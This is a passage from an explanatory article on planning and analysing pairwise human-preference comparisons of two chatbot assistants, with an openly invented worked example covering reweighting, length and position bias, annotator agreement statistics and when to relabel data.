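The method also uses only the answers, not the prompts. Adding information about the prompt hardly improved predictions on average, perhaps because an answer often reveals what the user asked. On Anthropic's comparisons, however, letting the effect of an answer depend on the prompt raised the AUC of the embeddings from 0.647 to 0.674. Each feature has one weight for all requests, so Arena's 19 points for formatting don't show whether users want headings for a particular kind of request, such as a condolence letter.

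## A worked collection and analysis plan

Suppose a company wants to know whether users of its general-purpose chatbot would prefer assistant A or assistant B. It hires 25 annotators to compare the two assistants' answers to 1,250 prompts. One annotator judges each pair, without knowing which assistant wrote which answer. The annotators pick a winner in 1,000 pairs and call the other 250 ties. The study and its results are invented, but the checks come from real collections.

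The team starts with a pilot of 100 comparisons, which it excludes from the analysis. Lambert expects buyers of preference data to discard a larger share of early batches than later ones because of quality problems, so it is cheaper to find confusing instructions before the main collection starts. The win rates below are shares of the 1,000 decisive votes. The team reports ties alongside them and could also fit a model that includes ties, such as Davidson's.

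### What each record holds

In the example record, a user has asked for an email to a landlord about broken heating.

| Field | Example | What the team can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt source and type | Chat log; writing request | Whether the mix of prompts matches deployment |
| Order shown | A left, B right | Whether one side of the screen wins more often |
| Vote | A | Which assistant people prefer overall |
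| Kind of tie | None (the options are both good, both bad and no difference) | Whether a tie means that either answer would do |
| Strength | Better (the options are slightly better, better and much better) | Whether a split vote is a close call or a real disagreement |
| Dimension ratings | Correctness: A 4, B 3. Verbosity: A 3, B 2 | Whether the longer answer still wins when correctness is equal |
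| Reason | "B doesn't ask for a repair date" | Whether annotators judge what the instructions asked them to judge |
| Annotator | Number 17 | Consistency, agreement and unusual habits |
| Token counts | A 212, B 140 | Whether length predicts the vote |
| Loading time | A 3.1 seconds, B 1.9 | Whether speed predicts the vote or gives away the model |

Recording which annotator made each judgment is easy to forget, but some patterns can't be explained without it. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026, *PRIMEAPE*) had 15 annotators compare answers in seven languages on five criteria. When asked which answer sounded more natural, annotators called a tie in 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French pairs, although both sets used translations of the same 20 requests. With so few annotators per language, the habits of one or two people could explain the gap.

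In 10.2% of the comparisons in *PRIMEAPE*, the annotator preferred one answer on one specific criterion and the other answer on a different criterion. Only the separate ratings show this trade-off.

### Why the ratings can't replace the vote

Collecting both ratings and pairwise choices would be redundant if the higher-rated answer always won. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether it does, using 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. One group of annotators rated each answer on its own from 1 to 7. Another group saw the answers in pairs and chose one or called them equal. The researchers averaged three people's ratings for each answer, rounded the averages, and compared the result with the majority choice of three people from the other group.

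| Ratings and choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| Gave a winner in one case and a tie in the other | 45.0% |
| Gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

The paper's main finding is that ratings and choices disagree about 60% of the time. In most of those cases, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Rounding creates some of the ties, since averages of 3.67 and 4.33 both become 4. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

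The 40.6% match is still only a little better than chance, since two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same proportions of wins and ties would agree on about 33% of pairs. But the people who made choices didn't agree much with each other either. When the researchers compared a fourth person's choice with the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", the score was 62.7%. Guessing with the same proportions would score about 55%. Much of the mismatch between ratings and choices may therefore come from noisy judgements of similar answers rather than from the two formats measuring different things.

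The feedback format affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to 553 new requests. Annotators then compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. An unselected answer won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained model's picks won 39.2%, and the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1%. When annotators instead rated the answers one at a time, the two reward models improved the win rate by nearly the same amount, 5.0 and 4.3 points.

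A team that collects both overall votes and ratings could therefore pick whichever favours the assistant it likes. To prevent this, the company in the example decides in advance that the overall vote settles which assistant people prefer, and uses the ratings only to investigate why. Annotators vote before they rate, so that they don't just add up their ratings and choose the higher total. They may then adjust their ratings to justify the vote, so the team has other people rate a sample of the answers.

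### When the prompts don't match deployment

Many of the study's prompts might come from early testers who were programmers. Coding could then make up 40% of the collected prompts but only 12% of what users ask in deployment, which is about the same share as in Scale AI's chat app.

| Type of request | Decisive votes | Won by A | A's win rate | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 400 | 240 | 60% | 12% |
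| Everything else | 600 | 270 | 45% | 88% |

The raw win rate adds up the votes as they came in:

(240 + 270) / 1,000 = 51%

Reweighting replaces the collected shares with the deployment shares:

0.12 × 60% + 0.88 × 45% = 46.8%

A is ahead by the first calculation and B by the second, although both use the same votes. The raw figure applies to a population of users in which two in five requests are for code, and the company's users ask for code at a different rate.

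The team also needs to know how far chance could have moved these figures. The standard error of a win rate *p* based on *n* votes is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), and a result less than about two standard errors from 50% could easily be luck. For the raw rate, the standard error is 1.6 points, so 51% is no evidence of a lead. The reweighted rate has a larger standard error:

√(0.12² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 400 + 0.88² × 0.45 × 0.55 / 600) = 1.8 points

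The standard error is larger after reweighting because each vote on a coding prompt counts as 0.3 of a vote and each other vote as about 1.5. The 1,000 weighted votes are about as informative as 754 unweighted ones. The reweighted rate is 1.8 standard errors below 50%, so B's overall lead isn't secure either.

The results by type are firmer. A's 60% on coding is about 4 standard errors above 50%, and its 45% elsewhere is about 2.5 below. If the company needs an overall verdict, it should buy more votes on ordinary requests. If A's win rate on them stayed the same, 600 more would put the overall figure about 2.5 standard errors below 50%, while 600 more coding votes would hardly change its standard error.

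The 12% is an estimate, usually from a language model's classification of a sample of logs, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Each extra percentage point of coding raises A's reweighted rate by only 0.15 points, so A would lead overall only if coding made up more than a third of requests. The team should classify the logs and the collected prompts the same way, because the weights would be wrong if spreadsheet formulas counted as coding in one set but not the other.

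Ties change the weights slightly. Coding makes up 12% of all requests, but if it produces fewer ties than other requests, it makes up a larger share of the decisive votes. If 10% of coding comparisons and 25% of the others end in ties, coding accounts for 14% of the decisive votes in deployment, and A's rate becomes 47.1%.

Reweighting also assumes that the collected prompts of each type resemble the deployed ones. The programmers may have asked A and B to debug long programs, while most users want a short script explained. If B is better at explaining short scripts, 60% is the wrong figure for coding, and no choice of weights will correct it. The team would have to collect prompts from those users.

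### When one assistant writes longer answers

Now suppose the same study had a matching mix of prompts but a difference in length, with A's answer longer in 700 of the decisive pairs and shorter in 300.

| A's answer is | Decisive votes | Won by A | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 700 | 420 | 60% |
| Shorter | 300 | 135 | 45% |

The raw win rate is (420 + 135) / 1,000 = 55.5%, which is about 3.5 standard errors above even. It looks like a clear win for A. But A has the advantage of the longer answer in most pairs, so the team also calculates the rate with equal weight on each group:

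(60% + 45%) / 2 = 52.5%

This estimates how often A would win if it wrote the longer answer exactly half the time. The standard error is:

½ × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 700 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 300) = 1.7 points

The adjusted lead is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Style control with a single yes-or-no term for length would give almost the same answer, 52.6%. Arena's version, which uses the size of the length difference, would make better use of the token counts, but the two-group calculation is easy to check by hand.

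After the adjustment, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 56%. This includes the raw figure, so the adjustment doesn't prove that A and B are equally good. A clearly does better when its answer is longer, since the 15-point gap between the groups is more than 4 standard errors. It is much less clear how much of A's lead remains without the extra length.

Like Arena's correction, this adjustment also doesn't separate padding from useful detail. And it can remove too much of A's lead, because the 300 pairs in which A gave the shorter answer aren't a random sample of requests. Suppose A refused in 60 of them and won only 6 of those. It then won 129 of the other 240, or 54%. Weighting that figure equally with the 60% gives 57%, which restores the adjusted lead. The refusals should still count against A in the overall result, because users get them too. But in this example the low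 win rate for short answers mostly reflects refusals, which a penalty on long answers wouldn't fix.

### A rule that always picks the longer answer

In the same table, the longer answer won 420 times when it was A's and 165 times when it was B's, so always picking the longer answer would correctly predict the vote in 58.5% of the 1,000 cases. Always picking A would do so in 55.5%.

If the company trains a reward model on these votes and it correctly predicts 60% of held-out ones, it is 1.5 points more accurate than counting words. Without that baseline, the team would compare 60% with a coin toss and overestimate what the model had learned. The team has to test the word-count rule on the same held-out pairs as the model, because the rule's accuracy varies between datasets. Mikhailov and colleagues found that people chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons. Bansal and colleagues capped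 answers at 128 tokens, which left little room for large differences in length. Their chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, so the rule would probably have been of little use.

The team should also calculate the baseline separately for small and large differences in length. In *PARIKSHA*, people's slight preference for longer answers grew with the difference in length up to about 100 words, then weakened. The researchers suspect that some of the much longer answers contained gibberish. Mikhailov and colleagues found that the AI judges they tested chose the longer answer about as often as people did when lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9 percentage points more often when one answer was at least twice as long. If a team replaced annotators with such judges, an average over all pairs would show little of this extra preference for longer answers.

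### Checks on order and consistency

The team puts A on the left in half of the comparisons. Suppose that, among the decisive votes in the length example, A wins 290 of 500 on the left (58%) and 265 of 500 on the right (53%). The left-hand answer seems to have a small advantage, though the difference is only 1.6 standard errors. Any such advantage cancels out of A's overall win rate of 55.5% because A appears equally often on each side. If A had been on the left in 800 of the 1,000 pairs, the same advantage would have raised its rate to 57%.

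If some models' answers appear first more often than others', the effect can also look like a bias in the annotators. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which could explain the second answer's small advantage. In PRIMEAPE, annotators preferred the first answer in 58% to 64% of decisive judgements on every criterion except safety. That would be a large position bias if each model came first equally often, but it could reflect the models' quality if some came first more often than others. *PARIKSHA* showed each model's answers first and second equally often and found no particular preference for either position.

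Annotators' opposite habits can cancel out in an average, so the team also needs a figure for each person. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes one method. Annotators saw 15 pairs and then the same 15 in reverse order, and the researchers calculated the share of pairs on which each person's choice showed a bias.

The company combines this with a consistency test, in which it shows 100 pairs to their original annotators again at least a week later, with the order reversed in half of them. If every pair were reversed, a changed vote could come from either the new order or an unstable judgement. Suppose annotators repeat their vote on 42 of the 50 pairs shown in the same order and 40 of the 50 shown in reverse. The difference of 4 percentage points is well within chance, so most of the changes seem to come from unstable judgements. With only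 50 pairs in each group, though, the test would reliably detect only a large position effect.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that PRISM annotators were sometimes inconsistent when they scored nearly identical exchanges more than once on a 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100. A greeting offers little to judge, so those scores are probably weak evidence of how consistently the annotator would score more substantial answers. The repeated pairs should therefore include some with a clear difference in quality, where a changed vote is a stronger sign of unreliable judgement.

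Before the main analysis, the team randomly drops one of the two votes on each repeated pair so that these pairs don't count twice. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did the same with its repeated questions.

### Agreement beyond chance

Consistent annotators may still disagree with each other. PRIMEAPE can't show how much, because only one person labelled each pair before review. The company gives 200 of its pairs to two more annotators each and finds that two annotators of the same pair give the same verdict (A, B or tie) 68% of the time.

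Some of that agreement would happen by luck. In the length example, 44.4% of all verdicts are for A, 35.6% are for B and 20% are ties. Two people who voted at random in those proportions would agree 0.444² + 0.356² + 0.2² = 36.4% of the time. Kappa, which NVIDIA used for HelpSteer2, corrects for this:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.68 − 0.364) / (1 − 0.364) = 0.50

This is close to the 0.54 that *PARIKSHA* reports for a form with the same three options. Agreement in that study was lower on questions about local culture (0.50) than on health and finance (0.57), which is a reason to calculate agreement separately for each type of request.

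Kappa can mislead when one answer is rare, as "both bad" may be. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which annotators said yes only 11.8% of the time when asked whether a response was complete. The reported statistics imply that two annotators agreed in about 88% of cases. Kappa was only 0.411, because its formula gives a chance agreement of 79% when annotators say no this often. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, uses a chance agreement of about 21% and comes out at 0.846. Neither figure alone describes the data well, so the team should also publish the raw agreement and the frequency of each answer.

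Krippendorff's alpha is more suitable for the dimension ratings. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that it can handle more than two annotators, missing labels and ordered scales, so a disagreement between 3 and 4 counts for less than one between 0 and 4. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha was 0.571 for one person's grade on such a scale, which is too low to rely on, but the reliability of a panel's average was 0.802. The company can therefore use averaged ratings to compare groups of answers.

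The remedy for low agreement depends on its cause. In the example, annotators match their own earlier vote 84% of the time when the order is the same, but match each other only 68% of the time. The gap suggests that annotators have different standards and that carelessness isn't the whole explanation. They may want different things or read the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if a colleague takes it to mean "supportive". The written reasons are the best place to look for these differences.

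### Trimming the longer answers

To find out whether annotators chose A's answers because they were longer, the team has to change the length. For 200 of the 700 pairs in which A's answer was longer, an editor cuts A's answer to about the length of B's without removing any information. New annotators then judge the original and trimmed pairs, and nobody sees both versions of the same pair.

The team chooses the 200 pairs at random, regardless of which answer won. If it took only pairs that A had won, A would do worse the second time even without any editing, because some of its wins were luck. The team also has voters compare A's trimmed answer with B's, not with A's original. Voters who saw both versions of A's answer would easily notice the padding, whereas voters comparing A with B may mistake it for thoroughness.

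If A wins about 60% of the time both before and after trimming, the extra words didn't raise its win rate. If its rate falls to 50% after trimming, they probably did, provided that the editor kept the content and tone the same. With 200 decisive votes on each version, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so this test can detect a fall of 10 points but not one of 3.

Some answers will be impossible to shorten without losing information. The team should count these, because they are direct evidence that some of A's length is content, and replace them with other pairs. The result then applies only to answers that could be shortened without losing information.

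The pilot and the main collection need 1,350 judgements. The checks add 900 (400 for the extra annotators, 100 for the repeats and 400 for the trimming test), for a total of 2,250. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators took 12 minutes per comparison and earned $25 an hour on average, or $5 a comparison. At that rate, the plan would cost the company $11,250 and take 450 hours of annotators' time, with two fifths of both going to the checks. A simpler form would be quicker, since those annotators had to write a reason for each of five criteria.

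### When to relabel, find new prompts or claim less

The team should decide what it will do about a bad result before it sees one.

| Result | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators often change their votes on pairs with a clear difference | Relabel, after fixing the instructions | The votes don't reliably record a preference |
| The reasons show that people understood the question differently | Relabel, with a clearer definition | The votes answer several questions at once |
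| One annotator has an extreme tie rate or nearly always picks one side | Relabel that person's pairs | The problem is limited to one source |
| A was on the left much more often than B | Relabel a sample with the sides reversed | Any position bias favours one assistant |
| A common type of request is missing or rare in the data | Collect new prompts | Weights can't supply missing votes |
| The leader changes after reweighting | Report each type of request separately, and collect new prompts if an overall verdict is needed | The overall result depends on the mix |
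| Annotators are consistent but hold strong, opposite preferences | Make a narrower claim | More votes would measure the split but not remove it |
| The lead becomes uncertain after adjusting for length | Make a narrower claim, and run the trimming test | The votes can't separate padding from useful detail |

Relabelling is the riskiest of these because it lets the team replace votes it doesn't like. Removing inconsistent annotators can change the result as well as reduce noise. In another dataset, PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half did. Filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half wasn't necessarily right. People who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to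 be inconsistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and harm ratings. The researchers also leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. The company should therefore keep the original votes and publish the result with and without the relabelled pairs.

A narrower claim can still be useful to the company. In the example with too many coding prompts, it could report that annotators preferred A for coding and B for other requests, and that B's small lead on the current mix of requests is uncertain. In the length example, it could report that annotators preferred A's answers as written, but that A's 5.5-point lead shrinks by 3 points when each assistant has the longer answer equally often. The company would need the trimming test to tell whether those 3 points come from padding.
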